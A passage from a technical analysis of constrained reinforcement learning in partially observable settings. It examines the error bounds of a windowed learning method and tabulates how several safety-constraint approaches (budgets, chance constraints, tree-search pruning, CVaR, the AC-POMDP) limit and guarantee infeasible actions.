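Forgetting the distant past is harmless only if it stops mattering. Zaccaria and colleagues assume that whenever two beliefs are updated with the same action and observation, the distance between them shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − κ. The error due to the window is then at most

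2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

For κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this is 200 × 0.5ˡ, which drops below 0.01 at l = 15. A learner could allow for the error by lowering its budget by the same amount. But with the five observations and four actions of the test problem, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁰ windows of that length, and the algorithm stores values for each. The assumption also fails on the simplest cliff path. If moves always succeed, a robot known to be in cell 1 and one known to be in cell 2 will still be in different cells after both go east, so the two beliefs never get closer.

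The window's error is compounded by one from estimating values from limited experience and another that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations. Reducing the latter tenfold takes 100 times as many iterations. In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid with unsafe cells, both the lost reward and the excess over the cost budget approached zero as K grew, and came closer to zero with longer windows. The main simulations used exact values in the windowed model, which removed the estimation error.

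The bound on how far cost exceeds the budget applies to the average over all iterations. A policy under budget early in training can therefore offset one over budget later, and no individual policy, including the last, is guaranteed to stay within budget. The proof also requires that some policy's cost be below the budget by a positive margin ξ. If costs can't be negative, this is impossible with a budget of zero, so the result doesn't cover a strict ban on infeasible actions. As the budget approaches zero, so does the largest possible ξ, and the bound on lost reward, which contains 1/ξ, grows without limit.

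The table below compares these approaches with the AC-POMDP. For planning methods other than tree search, the comparison assumes the solver has found a policy that satisfies the stated limit.

| Approach | What is limited | When the limit holds | Information needed | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-POMDP | infeasible actions, to none | at every choice | an exact feasibility report | no infeasible action, even with a wrong belief |
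| budget of zero, no report | expected number of infeasible actions, to zero | at every reachable history | all possible transitions and observations | no infeasible action if the support is correct |
| budget above zero | expected total cost | at the initial belief | correct probabilities | average cost over many runs within the budget |
| recursive constraints | expected cost so far plus expected future cost | at every reachable history | correct probabilities and a running allowance | no history with an expected total over the budget |
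| chance constraint | probability of any failure in a run | at the initial belief | correct probabilities and a list of risky states | failure with probability at most Δ |
| pruned tree search | probability of being unsafe | at every belief in the search tree | a simulator and a set of particles | the limit holds for the beliefs sampled so far |
| CVaR of immediate cost | nothing, but the worst states count for more | – | a simulator, particles and costs | no limit on cost or failure |
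| learning under a budget | expected total cost | on average over training | experience, fading influence of the past, and a budget with some slack | a bound on average overspending and lost reward |
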